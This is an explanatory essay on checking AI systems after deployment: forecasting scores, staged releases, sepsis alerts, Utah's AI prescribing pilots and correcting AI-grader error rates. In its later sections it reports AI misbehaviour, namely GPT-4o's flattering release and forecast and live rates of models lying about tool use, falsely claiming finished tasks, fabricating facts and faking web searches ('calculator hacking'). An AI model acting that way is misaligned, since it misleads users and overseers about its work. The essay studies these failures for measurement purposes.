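A tournament in which people and machines answer the same questions at the same time avoids the problem of the old baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs one between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance ($p = 0.935$). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20. A team of all 274 bots entered did much worse than the top ten, losing by about 12 points. A buyer who hears that "AI" forecasts as well as professionals therefore still needs to know whether the product on offer is one of the ten best.

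When a forecasting question has a prediction market, a system can score well by repeating the market's public price. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) analysed 25 rounds of ForecastBench and estimated that the models' forecasts added almost nothing to a prediction that already included the price. Newer models did not add more. In the only round with published human forecasts, superforecasters added at least ten times as much. The human comparison therefore rests on a single round, and the analysis comes from a company. Whatever the size of the effect, systems can still copy the price, and an auditor can prevent this by asking questions that have no market or by withholding the price.

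The Brier score also barely penalizes mistakes about rare disasters. Suppose an event has a true chance of 2% and a system puts it at 0.1%, twenty times too low. This error raises the expected penalty by $(0.001 - 0.02)^2$, or about 0.0004. Forecasting 60% when the true chance is 80% raises it by 0.04, about a hundred times as much. A system could therefore rank first while badly underestimating the risks that a government or an insurer would most want to know about.

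### Profit

Markets look like an ideal judge, since they are independent, quick to respond and hard to flatter. They are also extremely noisy. The standard measure of a trading record is the Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns. This is the $d/s$ of the earlier formula with years as the cases, so for a ratio $S$ and a record of $T$ years,

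$$t \approx S\sqrt{T}$$

A strategy with a ratio of 0.5 needs $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$ years to reach a t-statistic of 2. A ratio of 1 needs four years, and a ratio of 2 needs one. Looking at the account every day does not speed this up. Daily data contain about 250 times as many observations as yearly data, but each day's average gain is so small beside its random swings that the two effects cancel. Spreading the money over many unrelated bets does help, because it raises the ratio.

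In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency. After about two weeks Qwen3 Max was up by roughly 22%, GPT-5 had lost more than 60%, and four of the six had lost money. By the formula, even an excellent trader, with a ratio of 2, would have reached a t-statistic of only about 0.4 in that time. The final ranking was therefore almost worthless as a measure of skill, although the size of the losses showed that some models took very large risks.

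Large losses can expose a shared error much sooner. Zillow, a US property website, used its own pricing models to buy houses and resell them. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business, and it wrote down the houses it held by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. Thousands of purchases had gone wrong in the same direction within months, so the error was visible without 16 years of data.

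It is much harder to say what the losses show about the models. Zillow had been buying houses faster than it could renovate them, which led it to pause new purchases in October and left it holding many houses while prices changed. The houses it bought were also more likely to be ones it had overvalued, because an owner who gets an offer above the house's value tends to accept, and one who gets a low offer sells elsewhere. Even if a model's estimates are right on average, the company will then overpay for the houses it actually buys, and it will never see a resale price for the rest.

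### Courts and reverted code

A court can easily catch an AI system inventing a legal case, because it only has to check whether the case exists. In April 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin began a database of court decisions about such inventions. It held 2,334 decisions on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of new decisions fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 when it was a little over half gone, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter.

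Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. That is plausible, especially as lawyers seem to be using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But a case enters the count only if the opponent or the judge looks up the citation, the judge mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. According to his *AI Hallucination Cases* page, the database generally leaves out mere allegations and does not try to cover all fake citations. Judges may also stop writing about the problem as they grow used to it, and some recent cases may not have reached the database yet.

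The more important gap is that courts can easily check whether a cited case exists, but that check doesn't catch a false description of a real case. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents pointed out invented quotations in a brief. The lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a corrected version, which dropped the quotation marks but kept the wrong descriptions of the cases. The opponents noticed because they had every reason to read closely. No one has the job of finding an argument that an AI system should have suggested but didn't. Hicks counts arguments that quietly hurt the client among AI's legal mistakes, and a judge will normally have no reason to mention those. Contracts and private advice may never come before a judge.

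Software has an equivalent of the court's ruling. When a change to a program turns out to be bad, developers can revert it by submitting a second change that undoes the first. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at a company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the changes, and output per developer had roughly doubled. The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

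This is less reassuring than it seems, because someone has to notice a fault before they can revert the change, and the same study found that people were checking less. The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
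| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues also note that rapid growth dilutes the revert share, and that reverts miss many defects as well as code that works today but is hard to maintain. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but that they cannot rule out slower damage. This seems right, because a fault that crashes the product will be reverted under almost any system of review, while a subtle one may now be more likely to stay.

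The decline in review may not be universal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific accounts produced it.

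The company measured success by the number of changes merged per developer. Developers could game this target most easily by splitting work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues looked for this and found instead that the AI-written changes were larger. But the measure could not capture the loss of human review, so anyone who judged the programme by it would have seen only that merged changes per developer had doubled.

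### Work without a prompt verdict

Long-range strategy, conceptual research and policy argument have no equivalent of a best track. If an AI system advises a city to cut its police budget, the advice rests on a claim about how much crime there would be with and without the cut, but only one of those outcomes can be observed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes causal questions like this from conditional ones. The conditional question "If the Democrats win, will the economy be bad?" can be resolved if they win. But a bad economy may be the reason they won, so the answer does not show whether voting for them hurts the economy.

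People who think partial checks are possible have several proposals. One is to break a causal question into many conditional ones. A system could forecast the economy under every combination of ten yes-or-no circumstances, then compare pairs that differ only in who wins. That requires 1,024 forecasts, which would be impractical for a person but easy for a machine. However, only one of the combinations will occur, so this method produces an answer without checking it.

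The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to provide the missing check with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like to see what the decision caused. If a system forecasts the effects of decisions in the game much worse than it forecasts events, that is a reason to distrust its policy advice. Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to predict, but sees no obvious reason why the gap between the two kinds of forecast should be different there.

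Another approach is to score the parts of a long-range view that can be checked early. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) did this with predictions about AI, including Todd's own from March 2025. After 18 months, superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. For conceptual research, an auditor can check parts of the work, such as whether the sources exist and whether a proof is valid.

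Sceptics reply that success on the parts that can be checked may not carry over to the rest. There is some evidence for this from the Forecasting Research Institute, which tested AI systems about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Human forecasts can be similarly uneven. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an admired forecast of how AI would develop, held up while most of its political and cultural ones did not.

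Early results also tend to be few and closely related. Alexander recalls that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. The Brier score for that forecast is 0.90, near the worst possible score of 1, but events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. Todd's collection of misses in the same direction is better evidence, but all of them concern one trend over one 18-month period, so they are closer to one independent result than to dozens.

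Better data would also leave some errors and disagreements unresolved. A valid proof can start from a definition that doesn't capture the intended concept, and no event will reveal the mistake. Two people can agree on every consequence of a policy and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

These objections are strong reasons not to treat a good partial score as proof that a system's strategy is sound, but they do much less to excuse a bad score. If a system invents its sources, or cannot tell cause from coincidence in a game, that is a good reason not to follow its strategy. An auditor can apply the same reasoning by asking for written predictions of a strategy's early effects before anyone acts. If the system recommends the smaller police budget, the auditor can ask what emergency response times and reported burglaries should be in six months. Figures far from the predictions would count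 against the advice, but even accurate predictions would not show whether burglary would have been lower still with the old budget.

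## Releasing in stages so that failures can be traced

In a *staged release*, a developer introduces a new version of an AI system gradually and compares it with the old one, so that when something goes wrong, the developer can tell whether the new version caused it. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses in Austin after a faulty software release in August 2025, just as children were going back to school. Illegal passes might have risen then even with unchanged software, because the cars were meeting school buses again. If a random half of the fleet had stayed on the old software, a large difference between the two halves would have suggested that the release was the cause.

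### The stages

In *shadow running*, the new version gets a copy of each real request and the developer records its output, but users see only the old version's output. This shows how the new version would handle real inputs without putting users at risk. It can also measure accuracy if the outcome doesn't depend on which output people use. A hurricane takes the same path whichever forecast the NHC publishes, so a shadow forecast can be scored fairly. It is harder to score a shadow chatbot fairly, because the user's second message is a reply to the old version's first answer. AI agents are harder still to shadow, because the developer has to block any action with a real effect, such as sending an email, and so can't see what would have happened next.

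The developer then gives the new version to a small share of users, which engineers call a canary release. Real people now respond to the outputs, and the small share limits the damage. If a fault affects one use in 1,000 on a service with a million uses a day, a 1% share reduces the number of affected uses from 1,000 a day to about ten. But rare faults stay hidden, since a fault that affects one use in a million would turn up about once in 100 days. Developers also often start with employees or volunteers, who may use the system differently from everyone else. A canary release is therefore more useful for finding obvious faults than for measuring which version is better.

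To measure the effect of a new version, the developer needs a randomised comparison, in which chance decides who gets which version over the same period. Any differences between the two groups in age, skill or anything else are then due to luck, so a difference in outcomes too large for luck must come from the version. It is usually best to randomise by user rather than by request, because one answer can affect what a user asks next. If users influence one another, as nurses on a hospital ward do, the whole ward should get the same version. A randomised comparison can still mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. In 2025 OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o after users in such a test seemed to like it.

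Even after a full release, the developer can keep a small random group of users on the old version. Comparing them with everyone else helps reveal slow effects, such as users checking outputs less as they come to trust them. If results get worse in both groups at once, the cause probably lies outside the new version. The small group can't stay on the old version forever, because somebody has to maintain that version and, if the new one is better, these users go without the improvements.

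| Stage | What it can establish | What to log besides the common record | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | What the new version would output on real requests | Both versions' outputs, and any action the test blocked | An output that would have caused serious harm |
| Small share | Whether the system works with real people and live tools | How each user came to be in the group, and all complaints | One serious harm, or too many ordinary faults |
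| Randomised comparison | Whether the new version changes outcomes | The version assigned to each user and the version actually used | Clearly more harm than under the old version |
| Group on the old version | Slow effects, and changes in the outside world | The same outcomes in both groups for months | A clear result, or a security flaw in the old version |

### What to log and when to stop

The common record for each use should contain the exact version of the model, the full prompt with the developer's own instructions, the settings, every tool call and its result, what the user did with the output, and the eventual outcome. The settings should include the software that generates the responses, because OpenAI suspects that a difference in that software made its forecast of calculator hacking inaccurate. The log should also include requests that the system refused or passed to a person,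 so that someone can check later whether it was right to turn them away.

The team should write down its rules for stopping before the first user gets the new version, because people who have spent months on a product tend to find reasons to continue. One severe harm is enough reason to pause. For more common faults, the team can set a limit on the failure rate, but frequent checks make false alarms more likely. With a standard 5% significance test, two identical versions have a 5% chance of appearing to differ if the team checks once. If it checks five times and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 14%. The team can reasonably tolerate some false alarms about harm, because they only delay the release. It should require stronger evidence before accepting an early finding that the new version is better, because a mistake there exposes every user to that version.

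Each stage should also last longer than the outcome takes to appear. Withdrawing a version does not undo its effects, so the team must be able to use the log to find and contact the people it affected.

### Outcomes that change because people act

Even a complete log can mislead. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the 60 from deteriorating. The log shows 100 alerts and 20 deteriorations, so the model's *precision*, the share of its alerts that are correct, appears to be 20% when it is actually 60%.

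A far worse model could produce the same log of 20 deteriorations if only 20 of its 100 flagged patients were ever going to deteriorate and treatment helped none of them. An auditor who has only the log cannot distinguish this model, which helps nobody, from one that helps save 40 people. Retraining on the log would be dangerous because the next model would learn that patients like those flagged seldom deteriorate, and might stop flagging people who had stayed well only because of the alert.

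Shadow data would give the right precision. If the model runs silently and staff don't spot the danger themselves, the log records all 60 deteriorations, but alerts could have prevented 40 of them. Showing staff a random half of the alerts leads to fewer preventable deteriorations and also measures how much the alerts help. About 10 of the 50 patients whose alerts staff see deteriorate, compared with about 30 of the 50 whose alerts stay hidden. The hidden half gives the precision, $30/50 = 60\%$, and the difference between the halves shows that alerts prevent deterioration in 40% of flagged patients. About 20 patients still deteriorate who would not have if staff had seen every alert, so a hospital could justify this only while it truly doesn't know whether the alerts help. Randomised review is safer but provides weaker evidence. Doctors who have not seen the alerts judge a random sample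 of patients from their records, which yields opinions about what would have happened instead of outcomes.

Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem *performative prediction* in 2020. The idea is older, and *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, starts from results of the 1950s by the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, who asked whether a public forecast can still come true once people react to it. In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model with the smallest average error on data that the model does not affect. If the model does affect them, its average error becomes

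$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model, $\ell$ measures its error on a case $z$, and $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases that arises once the model is in use. In the hospital, 60 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorate when the model runs silently, and 20 deteriorate when it is live. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) makes the same point in causal terms by describing the use of a predictive model as an intervention.

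Acting on a prediction can make it false. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), so many drivers take the recommended fastest route that it becomes congested. Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. If a bank charges more interest to people its model rates as risky, some will default because of the higher payments, and the model will look accurate.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

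The hospital's log has an outcome for every flagged patient, but in other settings a decision can prevent the outcome from occurring at all. This problem is called *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions, the main example in the 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A court can learn whether a defendant would miss a hearing only by releasing them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the same problem in health care, child welfare, hiring, credit and content moderation.

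*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a judge may have noticed something in court that is missing from the data, so released defendants may not show how jailed defendants who resemble them would have behaved. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything relevant. If judges jail every defendant of a certain kind, for instance, there are no released ones to compare them with. A decision-maker can avoid this by letting through a small random share of the cases it would normally turn away, which is reasonable for small loans but much less so for defendants who might be violent.

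*Verification bias* is a related problem in which the true answer is available, but people check it mainly for cases the system flagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model flags 80 of them and 90 healthy people. Doctors test everyone it flagged but only 10% of the rest, so they find two of the 20 ill patients it missed. Among the patients tested, the model flagged 80 of 82 who were ill, or 98%, although it flagged only 80% of all ill patients. It also appears to have cleared only 81 of 171 healthy people, or 47%, when it cleared 90% of all healthy people.

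If the doctors chose that 10% at random, each unflagged patient they tested represents ten, so the two missed illnesses become 20 and the model's score falls to the correct 80%. No correction this simple works if they tested the patients who looked sickest, which is why even a small random audit of rejected cases is valuable.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, show how these problems combine. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals went on to use. Researchers usually evaluate such models by their AUC, the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of Epic's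 model gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model used antibiotics as an input, which was likely a weakness. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so a high score could just reflect the doctor's suspicion.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. When the second version went live, the hospitals kept the first running silently, so both scored the same patients.

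| Range across four health systems | Version 1 (silent) | Version 2 (live) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Precision, when set to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The comparison may favour version 2, because only its alerts could influence doctors. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if somebody had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Acting on the alerts could therefore make the model look better than it was, whereas in the invented hospital it made the model look worse. The study also missed untreated sepsis patients, which is a form of verification bias.

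Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests the new alerts did not create many extra diagnoses. Version 2 also did better when they counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The improvement is therefore probably real, though its size is less certain. Running both versions silently would have given a cleaner comparison, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

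The results also show why each hospital needs its own test. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, 95 health organisations were using version 2, and more than 100 were still using version 1.

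### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. The app uses a questionnaire and a face scan, and can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. The rules for moving between stages come from the company, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient gets it. For up to 500 patients after that, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, physicians check only a sample. To advance, the app needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

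Accounts of the later reviews differ. ABC News describes checks at least weekly in the second stage and a 10% sample each month in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews followed by a weekly sample.

The first stage can catch plainly unsuitable prescriptions before they do harm. But a lack of adverse events at this stage is weak evidence about the app, because the physicians will have stopped the dangerous prescriptions. The hospital's log was misleading for the same reason. The prescriptions they refused, and how much harm each could have done, are far more informative. Physicians can also miss anything that the photographs and questionnaire leave out. Seeing the app's answer first may sway them, so some could write their own prescription before looking at it.

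In the second stage, the app's mistakes can reach patients, so this stage can reveal allergic reactions and misunderstood instructions. It lasts at least eight weeks because acne creams often take six to twelve weeks to work, and a shorter stage could end before anyone knew whether the treatment had failed. Even 500 patients are too few to reveal rare harms.

A 10% sample in the third stage has a 10% chance of including any particular mistake. A fault would have to occur 22 times to have a 90% chance of appearing in the sample, because $1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$. Physicians will also review every side effect and every case that the app escalates, which should reveal visible harms sooner. Pooling those cases with the random sample would inflate the estimated error rate, because they are much more likely to contain errors.

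An earlier Utah pilot shows why auditors should also check the requests a system refers to physicians. Since January 2026, an AI from Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to physicians. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals and thought 69% of the referrals appropriate. They therefore disputed about 65 renewals and 87 referrals per 1,000 requests, so an audit of renewals alone would miss more than half of the disagreements. An unnecessary referral is usually less harmful than a mistaken renewal, but it can still delay a patient's medicine.

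Agreement with physicians is also a less reliable standard than it seems, because whether a system reaches 95% may depend partly on which physicians review it. The 91% rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases, and, according to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. Those early results came from Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though the state has since begun an outside evaluation. A third pilot, by the company Legion, has a stricter threshold that neither of Doctronic's figures would meet. It requires more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, or at most four disagreements, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*.

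### Who bears the cost of learning

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. It complained that it learned of the pilot only after launch and argued that renewing a prescription requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

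The argument for learning this way is that a state can't get proof of safety in real use if it forbids a system until it has that proof. Delay can also hurt people. About one in three Americans live where health care is hard to reach, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, and Nolla's chief executive argues that the app can help people who would otherwise wait a long time or go without care. Utah's early experience modestly supports this argument. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and the company had rated every disagreement with its physicians as a minor-to-moderate risk or less, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

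The state's reply to the board is convincing for the first phase but much less so for later ones, when physicians will see a renewal only after the patient has it, if at all. A draft state law of November 2026 reflects this difference by defining "meaningful review" as a clinician's evaluation of the specific output before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Later checks would not qualify, because they can find a mistake only when it is too late to protect the patient who received it.

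The board also warned that patients who keep renewing without proper assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A count of serious incidents over a few months would not detect this. The state would need to spend at least that long following a comparison group of similar patients who renew through their own doctors, which is a strong reason to keep such a group after a full release.

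Gradual release limits how many people a fault harms, but not how severe each harm is. It suits acne cream, because a bad reaction is usually visible and the patient can stop using it. Developers of systems that could cause a stroke or delete a company's only records should rely more on shadow running and human approval, because gradual release is much less suitable for them.

Developers can accept liability for some of the harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm from its app's outputs, although this helps only patients who realise what harmed them and can prove it. Nolla's patients have also given informed consent, but bystanders get no such choice. The children leaving the bus in Atlanta, for example, had no say in which software the Waymo car was running.

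## Measuring failure rates in live traffic

Once every user has the new version, nobody can review every response, so the developer has to estimate the failure rate from a sample. User reports can't replace that estimate. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, estimates each day what share of views go to posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) reports that these estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports.

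A sound measurement takes six steps:

1. Define the failure in writing and decide what to count. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A problem can therefore look seven times as common per user as per message.
2. Draw a random sample from all the uses in question, and state which uses it leaves out.
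3. Freeze the grader, including its model version, instructions and settings. Otherwise a change in the grader can look like a change in the system.
4. Run the grader on the sample, and have people label some of the same responses without seeing its answers.
5. Use the human labels to estimate how often the grader is wrong, and correct the rate.
6. Report a range as well as a single figure.

The definition of a failure limits how exactly its rate can be measured. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

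### Putting a range on the rate

If a random sample of $n$ responses contains $k$ failures, and failures are rare, the 95% range for the true rate is roughly

$$\frac{k \pm 2\sqrt{k}}{n}$$

With 40 failures in 400,000 responses, the estimate is 10 per 100,000 and the range is about 7 to 13. This approximation is poor when the number of failures, $k$, is below about ten, and useless when $k$ is zero, because the range then has no width.

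For a sample with no failures, an auditor can use the *rule of three*. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A clean sample of 100,000 responses therefore rules out rates above about 3 per 100,000, but not a rate of 2.

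Both formulas assume the responses are independent. If one user sends the same request 50 times, the 50 replies contain little more information than one. The auditor can avoid this problem by taking one response per user, or allow for it by repeatedly resampling whole users and measuring how much the estimate varies.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader's *sensitivity*, $r$, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its *false-positive rate*, $f$, is the share of good responses that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the share of responses it flags is

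$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for AI graders. The correction works well for common failures but can be unreliable for rare ones. If 10 of every 100,000 responses are failures, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags nine of the failures and about 100 of the 99,990 good responses. Only about 8% of the flagged responses are failures.

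If the auditor knows both error rates exactly, the correction recovers the true rate of 10. But suppose the auditor believes that the false-positive rate is 0.10% and is slightly wrong:

| Actual false-positive rate | Flags per 100,000 | Corrected estimate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 119 | 21 |
| 0.10% | 109 | 10 |
| 0.09% | 99 | −1 |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point can double the estimate or make it negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers make similar points, and sets negative results to zero. That is reasonable if nobody takes the zero as proof that the failure never happens. The study also varies the grader's error rates when calculating its 95% ranges. Leaving out this uncertainty would make the ranges far too narrow in the example above.

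More human labels would help, but they are expensive. To estimate a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 380,000 good responses. If they labelled that many randomly chosen responses instead, they could count the failures directly and get a more precise answer without the grader.

People have much less to read if they check only the flagged responses. In the example, they would read 109 of the 100,000 responses and find nine real failures. Dividing nine by the 90% sensitivity gives an estimate of 10 failures, with a range of about 5 to 19. With a million responses, they would read about 1,090 flagged responses, and the range would narrow to about 8 to 12 failures per 100,000.

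Checking flagged responses doesn't reveal the failures that the grader misses. If people read 1,000 unflagged responses and found no failures, by the rule of three there could still be as many as 300 per 100,000, thirty times the true total in the example. Auditors therefore usually estimate the grader's sensitivity from a collection of known failures, but the collection can be small, and its failures may be easier to spot than those in live traffic. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with Claude might undermine users' autonomy, checked its main graders against 350 human labels but did less to validate its graders of actual harm, because cases were so rare.

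Sensitivity can be very low. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 generated conversations, the automated check that decides whether the agent passes flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. By the rule of three, the check probably catches fewer than 13% of such defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't help here because there are no flags to scale up.

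The AI grader had detected many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 conversations from a set of 220. But it could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. It filed 113 of its 114 notes about shopping carts and order confirmation under "brand voice". Those scores didn't affect the check's result, because its designers had built it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. An auditor could discover such a fault by planting known failures in the traffic and seeing whether they appear in the final count.

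The error rates also need rechecking after each release. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing them for another model assumes the grader judges both models equally well. A new model whose mistakes are harder to spot would violate this assumption and seem safer than it is.

### Forecasting rates with old conversations

A developer can use the same measurements to forecast failure rates before release. In *deployment simulation*, Williams and colleagues took a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each conversation off after the sampled message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a frozen grader counted the known kinds. After release, OpenAI ran the same grader on live traffic and compared the results with the forecasts.

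The method covers only one new reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model over several turns. Early experiments with longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hate speech to false claims of having finished a task. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the live results. They improved the method and revised the figures after the model was released, so this was a fair test but not strictly a pre-release forecast. They tested the method on the earlier releases retrospectively.

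Simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the baseline, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. Without the three extremism cases, in which no model failed on any test prompt, the gap narrows to nine out of ten against seven out of ten. In the 14 cases where the live rate changed less, simulation was right eight times and the baseline nine times.

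A much cheaper forecast is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, simulation did better than this in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall ($p = 0.66$). Some of the forecasts were excellent and others were badly wrong:

| Failures per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
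| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking, the fake web searches that began with GPT-5.1, would almost disappear, but its rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

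Simulation predicted the new failure rate better than the previous version's rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. Williams and colleagues suggest that simulation has its own bias, which matters most when rates change little. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help a developer decide which forecasts to trust, because nobody knows before release which rates will change substantially.

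The overall comparison was also sensitive to a single typing error. The researchers had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting this raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. They published the error along with the original forecasts, so readers can see how much the conclusion changed.

The search for unfamiliar misbehaviour has had only one positive test, which showed in retrospect that the automated audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common, and rarer problems would be harder to find.

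### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed or because the replay differs from the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the traffic then match live use, so any remaining difference must come from the replay environment, apart from chance. The total error is the product of two ratios:

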